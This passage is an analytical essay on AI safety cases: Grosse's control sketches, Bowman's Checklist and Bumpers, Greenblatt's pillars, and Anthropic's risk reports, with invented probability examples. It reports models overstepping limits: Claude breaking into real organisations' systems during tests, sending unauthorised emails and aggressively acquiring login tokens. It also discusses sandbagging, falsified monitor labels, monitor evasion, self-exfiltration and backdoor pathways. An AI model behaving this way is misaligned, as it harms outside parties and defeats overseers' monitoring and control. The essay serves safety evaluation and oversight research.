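Control also can't show that the model lacks abilities at the next level, ASL-5. If the model had such abilities and hid them during testing, a successful control argument implies that it would very probably keep hiding them in deployment. But a thief who stole the weights could run the model without the developer's tests and monitors. The model's best strategy would then be to hide its abilities until it was confident that it had been stolen. Grosse concludes that a full safety case would probably need separate evidence that the model has no ASL-5 abilities. Without that evidence, the developer has to rely on its security against theft.

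The test of the monitor has a similar weakness. The developer trains the model to play the attacker, and if the model holds back, the monitor will look better than it is. Grosse thinks it is especially hard to get the model's best effort, and inherently very difficult to reach rigorous guarantees about a model from its outputs alone.

### How the sketches fit together

Grosse presented the sketches separately for clarity and expected a real case to combine them, perhaps with entirely different principles. Each of the other two sketches could fill a gap in the control argument.

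The monitor has to be a model that the developer trusts, and in the sketch the developer treats the chance of sabotage by that model as negligible. The developer could use an older model that is too weak to deceive anyone. But a more capable monitor would understand more, and the incentives sketch is a way to justify trusting one. Feature detectors from the interpretability sketch could then show the monitor some of what happens inside the model it watches. The same sketch's steering test for sandbagging could also provide the separate evidence about greater abilities.

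Only the incentives sketch addresses P(misaligned), and it does so mainly for the monitor. A developer that combined all three sketches as written would still have no upper bound on the probability that its most powerful model is misaligned, so its case for that model would rest on the second factor.

Combining arguments in this way does not always add a layer of protection. If the developer trusts its monitor because of the incentives argument, a mistake in that argument also undermines the control argument. Building feature detectors into the monitor may make it much better, but it leaves the developer with one strong safeguard when it could have had two separate ones. The developer can multiply the safeguards' failure rates only if the safeguards fail independently.

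### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned, and two safeguards are meant to stop a misaligned model from causing a catastrophe. One fails 5% of the time and the other 20%. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail 1% of the time (0.05 × 0.20). The overall risk of catastrophe is then 10% of that, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that a shared cause defeats both safeguards 3% of the time, while each safeguard's total failure rate stays the same. In the remaining 97% of cases, the better safeguard fails about 2.1% of the time (0.02 ÷ 0.97) and the weaker one about 17.5% (0.17 ÷ 0.97), so they fail together by coincidence in about 0.35% of all cases. Adding the 3% brings joint failure to about 3.35% and the overall risk to about 0.34%, more than three times the earlier figure. A developer that tested each safeguard separately would measure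 the same 5% and 20% in both situations.

The shared cause also changes which improvements are worth making. If the failures were independent, cutting the weaker safeguard's failure rate from 20% to 10% would halve the risk. With the shared cause, the same improvement would reduce the risk only from about 0.34% to 0.31%. A developer that knew nothing about how the failures were related could not promise a joint failure rate below 5%, because the weaker safeguard might fail every time the better one did. It could promise only that the risk was at most 0.5%, the same as with the better safeguard alone.

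### Shared causes in the sketches

The red-blue game is one such cause. Grosse uses the same rules and winning conditions to validate the interpretability procedure and the control procedure. The red team has to justify its models as plausible products of training, so neither game will include a form of misalignment that nobody considered plausible. The blue team could therefore win both games even if both procedures would miss that form of misalignment.

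All three sketches use weaker models for important tasks. These models label the features, can serve as the monitor in the control sketch, and sort honest scratchpads from deceptive ones. The developer trusts them because they are too weak to scheme, but they could also be too weak to recognise subtle deception by a stronger model. Grosse raises this problem for labelling features. If only a strong model could interpret the subtlest features, the developer would need to trust a model that might undermine oversight.

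Using a stronger model is not an obvious solution. In its July 2026 case studies, Anthropic reported frontier models falsifying labels for AI monitoring. Even an honest monitor can miss things. In May 2026, researchers writing on the company's alignment blog presented a benchmark of transcripts that evade AI monitors by exploiting their blind spots.

The sketches also depend on models that researchers made misbehave on purpose. The second factor in Grosse's formula concerns a model that really is misaligned, but the developer can estimate it only on deliberately misaligned ones. If natural misalignment is harder to detect, the measured failure rates of several safeguards will all be too low. More tests on the same models would make the estimates more precise without correcting this error.

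### *The Checklist* and Greenblatt's three pillars

Two months before the sketches appeared, Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, published *The Checklist* (2024), his view of what the company would need to do as AI approached and passed human level. He wrote that Anthropic should keep a small number of detailed best-guess safety cases and choose research partly by whether it would contribute to one of them. He expected a major success in interpretability to provide some of the most reliable parts of a case. He thought a strong case without such a success would need new findings from elsewhere, such as how the effectiveness of monitoring changes as models grow. He also wanted safeguards outside the model that would prevent serious harm even if the model tried to cause it, which is the aim of control.

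Bowman also described a process in which the safety teams build the case and other staff then check it. These staff, who include a team that stress-tests Anthropic's alignment work, examine the case's main claims sceptically and provide a second sign-off on important decisions. The board makes the final decision with support from the Long-Term Benefit Trust and outside partners. Bowman thought it would be difficult for the stress-testers to stay close enough to the work to understand it without contributing so much that they could no longer judge it. He thought the most urgent safety problem that Anthropic could not directly address was the lack of widely respected outside organisations to judge such cases.

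Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and the lead author of the control paper, replied that he could not see how the safety case for ASL-4 would work. Bowman had listed promising kinds of research, but had not made clear whether he was relying on control. Greenblatt put the chance that mechanistic interpretability would reduce the risk tenfold, compared with simpler methods, at under 10%. For a threefold reduction, he gave it under 20%. He proposed three pillars instead:

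- AI control, which he hoped could reduce the risk more than tenfold. He thought developers could probably check most of that reduction.
- A search for signs of serious misalignment, both in models built for the purpose and in the models a company actually deploys.
- Miscellaneous methods that seem likely to help, such as making training harder for a model to exploit, but whose effect may be very difficult to measure.

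In terms of the formula, control reduces the second factor, while the search for misalignment provides evidence about the first. Greenblatt gave a figure only for control, and he did not expect all three pillars together to be enough. His example of a reasonable standard was a less than 0.5% risk of takeover, escape or severe sabotage throughout ASL-4. In the same discussion, he put the risk from AIs not much smarter than humans at around 25% if developers made only a token effort. A tenfold reduction would bring that to 2.5%, and reaching 0.5% would take a fiftyfold one. Greenblatt thought his proposal might work at the start of ASL-4 and could well be the best available if such models arrived soon. He therefore wanted companies to plan what they would do when they could not meet their safety targets.

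Greenblatt's criticism of *The Checklist* on security bears on the gap that theft leaves in a control argument. Bowman expected ASL-4 security to stop all but the most sophisticated attacks by states. Greenblatt argued that once AI could greatly accelerate AI research, its weights would need protection from even those attacks. He also doubted that the board gave a truly independent view, because he expected Anthropic's leadership to control it in practice and persuade it to defer to experts who agreed with them. If he was right, an error by the leadership could get past two of Bowman's human layers for the same reason.

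### Bumpers instead of a principled argument

Bowman responded the following April in *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), proposing that Anthropic rely less on argument and more on catching mistakes. He compares safety methods to the bumpers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Anthropic would train a model and audit it with many methods in parallel, including interpretability and attempts to provoke bad behaviour. If an audit found signs of misalignment, researchers would look for the cause, rewind training and try again. Once the model appeared well aligned, the company would deploy it and keep monitoring it.

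Bowman calls the methods "largely-independent lines of defense". He thinks that no single one would be robust enough, but that about half a dozen, each built to a high standard, should catch potentially catastrophic misalignment in any plausible early human-level system. To evade them all, a model would have to hide its intentions from both interpretability tools and readers of its written reasoning, and tell real opportunities from artificial ones, without being much more capable than the people checking it.

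Adding methods helps more when they fail independently. In another invented example, six methods that each miss a misaligned model 20% of the time would all miss it about once in 16,000 cases if their failures were independent. If a shared cause defeated all six 3% of the time, they would all miss it about once in 33 cases. Bowman acknowledges that correlated failures are possible and suggests using model organisms to look for them. He also wants a red team that knows every bumper to try to build a model that gets past them all. If the red team fails, he counts this as only indirect evidence of safety, because many other misaligned models are possible.

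Anthropic has since accidentally trained some models on their chains of thought, which risked weakening several of the methods at once. Bowman notes that these methods are more effective, both before and after deployment, when a model's reasoning is readable.

Repeated attempts create another problem, because each time researchers catch a fault and retrain, they may be selecting for a model that gets past the tests rather than one that is aligned. Bowman thinks excellent versions of all the bumpers might survive thousands of rounds, whereas only two or three bumpers could fail after a handful. He adds that the danger depends on how likely misalignment was before testing. Suppose the tests pass every aligned model and miss 1% of misaligned ones. If one training attempt in ten produces a misaligned model, a model that passes has about a 0.1% chance of being misaligned. If nine in ten do, the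 chance is about 8%. A long run of failed attempts suggests that the developer is closer to the second situation, even if the tests are no weaker.

The approach has caught ordinary errors. In a thread about work motivated by the bumpers agenda, Bowman described a problem that persisted through fairly substantial safety training. A colleague noticed that the team had apparently forgotten to include training data it had prepared, at least partly because of a typo in a configuration file. This supports Bowman's view that many alignment failures have simple causes that developers can find and fix. It is weaker evidence about models that try to avoid detection, because finding this error didn't require catching one.

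Bowman concedes that his approach "largely gives up on the ability to make highly-confident, principled arguments for safety". He accepts this because he doubts researchers will understand alignment well enough in time, and he expects competition to prevent companies from waiting. Control requires safeguards that hold even if the model is as misaligned as possible, whereas a developer using bumpers can add safeguards more selectively as it learns how aligned the model is. A misleading audit could therefore also lead the developer to choose safeguards that are too weak. Bowman expects the approach to become less reliable once models reason much better than humans, because they might find ways past the bumpers that no human red team would think to test. For models below that level, he argues that developers will reach most plausible levels of confidence faster with bumpers than with a deeper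 science of alignment, but he does not say how confident they should be before deploying a model.

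## The arguments Anthropic has published for real models

### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first published an argument of this kind for its own models in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) examined Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as practice for requirements that the RSP might later impose. They judged that there was a very low, but not fully negligible, risk that misaligned actions by these models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic had released Opus 4 in May, and the full report (Anthropic, 2025) relied mainly on evidence up to 20 August, so it assessed the model after its release.

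*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) explains that the argument changed a good deal while the team was writing it. The team spent about six months on the work and wrote about 60 pages. They had hoped to make three largely independent arguments: that the model cannot commit catastrophic sabotage, that it does not intend to, and that the company would notice and stop it if it tried.

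Bowman said the first pillar had become dubious because current models can "do a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitors them. He thought the second almost worked, since he was fairly convinced that the models had no hidden malign intentions, but he could not rule out that something in a single conversation would push a model out of its normal character and give the misaligned version a chance to do damage. On the third, he thought researchers knew what a convincing control argument would need, but no leading company had all the infrastructure for it, partly because of unresolved trade-offs over privacy and response time.

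The team worked backwards from the harm. It listed nine pathways to catastrophe, each defined by the critical action a model would have to take, such as tampering with safety experiments, stealing its own weights or sabotaging government decisions. It collected a few dozen small claims about the models' alignment and about which safeguards would respond in which situation. Then, for each pathway, it wrote a couple of pages using these claims together to argue that the risk was low.

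This layout lets a developer combine a partial alignment argument with a partial control argument on the same pathway, and neither has to hold everywhere. But the analysis doesn't cover a catastrophe that comes by a pathway outside the nine it lists. Bowman said the team kept refining the list until it felt reasonably confident that ruling out the nine would rule out sabotage more broadly, a judgement that no test in the report could confirm.

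Most of the work went into finding out who at the company would see a strange action by the model, whom they would tell and how quickly anyone would respond. This required talking to hundreds of people. Among other things, the work uncovered a file permissions problem that nobody had been tracking and that mattered for two or three of the pathways.

Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, both checked the result. The stress-testing team had the same information as the authors and wrote a critique. METR saw an unredacted version of the report and could request information from many parts of the company. Both groups disagreed with the authors on some points but agreed that the risk was very low. METR noted in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that Anthropic also meant the assessment to cover future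 models within a specified scope.

### Opus 4.6 and a threshold that was hard to apply

Anthropic prepared a sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 so that it would not rely solely on its uncertain judgement that the model fell short of AI R&D-4. The company again called the risk very low but not negligible.

The evidence behind that rating included some bad behaviour. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reports that Opus 4.6 had on rare occasions sent unauthorised emails to complete a task, and had aggressively acquired login tokens during internal use. In tests where it operated a computer, it had knowingly given small amounts of help towards chemical weapons. Anthropic attributed the misalignment to the model trying to finish its task by any means. The company expected narrow faults, such as a backdoor planted by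 poisoning the training data, to be especially hard to catch.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the decision to release the model under ASL-3 but thought the process behind it was breaking down. He pointed to the tests of whether the model could deceive its overseers. One test measured how well it could time harmful one-off actions, but Anthropic had not managed to draw out the model's full ability and had no replacement for the test. Another required the model to complete a harmful side task. Earlier models had often revealed the side task in their written reasoning, and Opus 4.6 was much better at avoiding this.

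Anthropic also had a model check 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for signs of sandbagging. Anthropic reasoned that a sandbagging model might keep this out of its written reasoning in some transcripts, but probably not in all of them. Mowshowitz doubted that this would remain true. The inference gets weaker as models improve on the side-task test, because a model that can keep one plan out of its written reasoning may be able to keep out another.

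METR (2026) reviewed the report as published on 11 February and then a revised version that Anthropic sent on 3 March. It found problems with some of the reasoning and warned that evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) might have weakened the alignment assessment. By April, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, as "very low, but higher than for previous models", and wrote that it would have to speed up its work on mitigations to keep risks low.

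### The eight claims of August 2026

The longest version of the argument is in Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* of August 2026, which assesses the company's models as of 15 July. The two that matter most are Mythos 5 and an internal model known only as Model 2. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was an exploratory version it did not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*). But staff use it heavily for coding and generating data, and most of the pathways to harm start inside the company.

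There are now eight pathways. A model could deliberately do poor work on safety research, or actively undermine it. It could leave backdoors in code, or poison training data, to help a misaligned successor. It could copy itself out of the company, or run unnoticed inside it. It could also sabotage research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

Anthropic divides misalignment that arises naturally into three kinds: known misalignment, unknown misalignment that is pervasive (it shows up across a wide range of situations), and unknown misalignment that is context-dependent (it shows up only in particular situations). For each kind, the risk depends on how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do and whether Anthropic would stop that harm in time.

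| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood and harm | Would Anthropic stop the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Already observed; expected harm low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely (Claim 3); no separate claim about harm | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm low (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

Two more claims cover what this division leaves out. Claim 7 is that the threat modelling is sufficient, so little risk lies outside the eight pathways. This claim has the same weakness as the pilot's list of nine, because it rests mainly on Anthropic having looked carefully for other routes and found none that mattered. Claim 8 is that there is little risk of someone deliberately engineering a misaligned model, because it would be hard to do undetected and few people would have a motive.

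Claim 1 replaces the old capability pillar. Anthropic now argues that its models are unlikely to have strong *covert* capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight it uses to evaluate and restrain them. It no longer argues that they are too weak to do serious harm. This makes the three pillars much less separate than Bowman's team had once hoped, because the arguments from alignment and safeguards are both weaker if models can hide misconduct. A lack of observed misconduct is then less convincing evidence of good alignment, and the safeguards are less likely to detect it.

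### How four weaker claims support "very unlikely"

The table shows why Claim 3 matters so much. Anthropic is only somewhat confident that it could contain a pervasively misaligned model that it did not know about, so the argument depends on there being no such model. It gives four reasons, and grades each of them lower than the conclusion:

- Earlier Anthropic models showed no severe pervasive misalignment, and the company trained the new ones in similar ways. This makes it *unlikely* in the new models (Claim 3.1).
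- Anthropic has deliberately trained models to be pervasively misaligned. It doubts that ordinary training would go so far, and the resulting behaviour was not subtle. This makes hidden misalignment of the same kind *somewhat unlikely* (Claim 3.2).
- The training that Mythos 5 and Model 2 actually received is *somewhat unlikely* to have produced it, since Anthropic would expect such behaviour to have appeared during training as well as in deployment (Claim 3.3).
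- The alignment assessment gave misalignment many chances to show itself, and Anthropic considers the assessment robust to evaluation awareness. This again makes it *unlikely* (Claim 3.4).

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 divided most of this material between two headings, one for prior expectations and one for the alignment assessment. Gathering it under a single claim makes it easier to see what each line of evidence contributes and what the lines have in common.

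The record of earlier models is reassuring only if those models could not have hidden their misconduct, which is Claim 1 applied to the past. Claim 3.3 depends on misbehaviour being visible in training, and Claim 3.4 on it being visible in tests. Claim 3.2 depends least on Claim 1, because the researchers knew in advance that the models it concerns were misaligned. But it assumes that natural misalignment is as easy to notice as the artificial kind. Anthropic became less sure of this claim after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Anthropic's later experiment with 80 flawed environments from its real training also complicates Claim 3.3.

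Whether "unlikely" twice and "somewhat unlikely" twice amount to "very unlikely" depends on the numbers behind the words and on how much the four lines of evidence overlap. In an invented example, a reader starts at even odds, and either of the stronger lines alone would lower the chance of hidden pervasive misalignment to 20%, while either of the weaker ones would lower it to 35%. If all four were independent, together they would lower it to just under 2%. A one-in-ten chance that the model can hide well enough to look clean on every line would raise the result to about 10%, and more evidence of the same four kinds would hardly lower it. With the same chance of hiding, a reader who started at 10% would end at a little over 1%. So "very unlikely" may well be right, but it would then depend mostly on the starting assumption and on Claim 1, for which Anthropic itself claims only "unlikely".

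Anthropic acknowledges the shared weakness, listing as a limitation that covert capabilities may be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than it believes. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that, according to the company, such awareness would make behavioural tests less informative, and models might also understand the monitoring well enough to exploit its gaps. The same fault would therefore weaken both the evidence for Claim 3 and the mitigations in Claims 5 and 6.

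The other claims about unknown misalignment rest on weaker versions of the same reasoning. For Claim 4, Anthropic applies the arguments from Claim 3 to context-dependent misalignment, where a rare fault is easier to miss, and adds that current models would struggle to get every step of a catastrophic plan right. For Claim 5, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably make several harmful attempts, that many would happen where the company is watching, and that the company would catch at least one in time to act.

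### The break-ins

On 30 July 2026, two weeks before its August report, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. In the report, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from very low to low. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic attributed the change to these incidents. Anthropic added that the evidence could still plausibly support the old rating.

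Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) later gave more detail. In the tests, which an outside partner had built, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. One fictional target also shared its name with a real website, according to ITmedia's report on Anthropic's new safety measures. Anthropic still found fault with the models, suspecting them of recklessness about possible harm and of motivated reasoning, in which a model explained away signs that the systems were real.

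These incidents are a better test of Claim 5 than of Claim 3. Nothing in this account suggests that the models were trying to hide, yet nobody stopped them. Anthropic found the three cases only afterwards, by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, said Anthropic had not fully answered whether these incidents were the only ones.

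The search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling material for METR. They recorded a fourth break-in, from January 2026, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into someone else's system. Anthropic did not know about this when it published its sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6 in February.

Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access and had Claude review them. The scan found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. This makes it much less likely that other break-ins of the same sort went undetected. It is weaker evidence against subtler misconduct, because finding four conspicuous cases does not show how often the method misses subtle ones, and the reviewer belongs to the same model family as the models under review.

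A separate set of tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, is harder to blame on a configuration error because AISI switched on internet access deliberately. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI reported this on 4 August. Anthropic had not reviewed the transcripts when it published the Risk Report ten days later, and it disclosed this as a caveat to Claim 2 (that the expected harm from *known* misalignment is low).

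The company's account of the break-ins has also changed. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reproduces a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were best understood as the result of misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later backed away from that explanation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. The explanation matters to the safety argument because misconfiguration calls for better containment, but if the model was reckless, its training needs to change, and it would be reckless in other settings too.

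### Eleven months without classifiers

The August report also disclosed a failure unrelated to the models' goals. When Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, its safety argument on weapons misuse relied on blocking classifiers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, those classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations with the models between that release and April 2026, a gap that covered 133 million chats. The Next Web considered this the most serious disclosure in the report.

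The 2025 argument met the policy's criteria on paper, but it lacked evidence that the main safeguard ran on all the traffic. Nobody at Anthropic had noticed this gap. Stronger classifiers or more attempts by outsiders to get past them would not have helped. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the site ai.rud.is, points out that the company retrospectively raised its risk rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than low.

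This kind of error is also a problem for the misalignment argument, because Claim 5 assumes that safeguards are running where Anthropic believes they are. After the break-ins, the company admitted that it had relied too much on a single layer of defence, the isolation of its test environments, and it added others. Extra layers reduce the damage from one configuration error, provided someone checks that each is switched on.

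### What METR could check

METR reviewed the misalignment section on 20 October. According to Mowshowitz's summary, it affirmed that the risk was low but questioned the methodology. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) calls the review "relatively lightweight" and says it was based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions. METR made minor changes after feedback from the company but did not change its conclusions.

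A reviewer in that position can find a gap in the reasoning but not an unmonitored channel or a missing set of transcripts. METR was better placed to find these in the pilot review, when it could question staff. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future, because they agreed to this review before Anthropic announced wider access for independent evaluators.

METR looked much more closely inside the company when it reviewed another part of the same report, on the risks from automated research. Its staff spent about 11 weeks with internal data and interviewed employees. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November,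 the reviewers again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but they thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic redacted some of the supporting material, and this time METR had the right to say so.

The disagreement matters because the RSP requires more once AI has doubled the rate of AI progress. METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance probably accounted for most of the increase. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, which includes values below and above the RSP's threshold. It also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who interpreted the findings to mean that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that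 many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research, and that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks.
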